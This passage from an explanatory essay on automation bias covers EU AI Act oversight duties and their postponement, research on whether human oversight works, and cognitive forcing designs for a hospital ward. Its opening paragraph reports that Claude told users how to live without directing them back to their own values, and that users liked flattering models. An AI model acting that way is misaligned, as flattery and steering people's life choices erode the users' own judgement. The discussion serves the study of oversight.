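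There is little public evidence on whether these instructions preserve people's moral judgement. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude told users how to live, but these took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they don't test it. Claude didn't direct those users back to their own values, which is what the instructions have to change. The companies' incentives may also work against the instructions, since users tended to like both these conversations and flattering models.

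### The European rule on over-reliance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

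An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The ward system could fall under either date, depending on how its maker classifies it.

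Knowing about a bias may not help people resist it. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from existing research that people mostly can't do what those policies expect. He warned that such rules can make a flawed system look safe. The manager might still confirm every name despite knowing about automation bias and having an override button.

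Making people think before they see a machine's answer seems to reduce deference more than explaining the answer does. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. All of these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the approach may be least useful for people who are already inclined to defer.

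A hospital could build this into its routine. *Rituals and Machines* argues that expecting individuals to use technology wisely blames them for conditions they don't control, and draws on Confucian ethics to suggest shared rituals instead. For example, whenever there was time, everyone on the ward could say which patient they would choose, and why, before anyone looked at the screen. They would keep practising and hear when colleagues disagreed. They might dislike the routine, though, because Buçinca's participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from over-relying on the AI.
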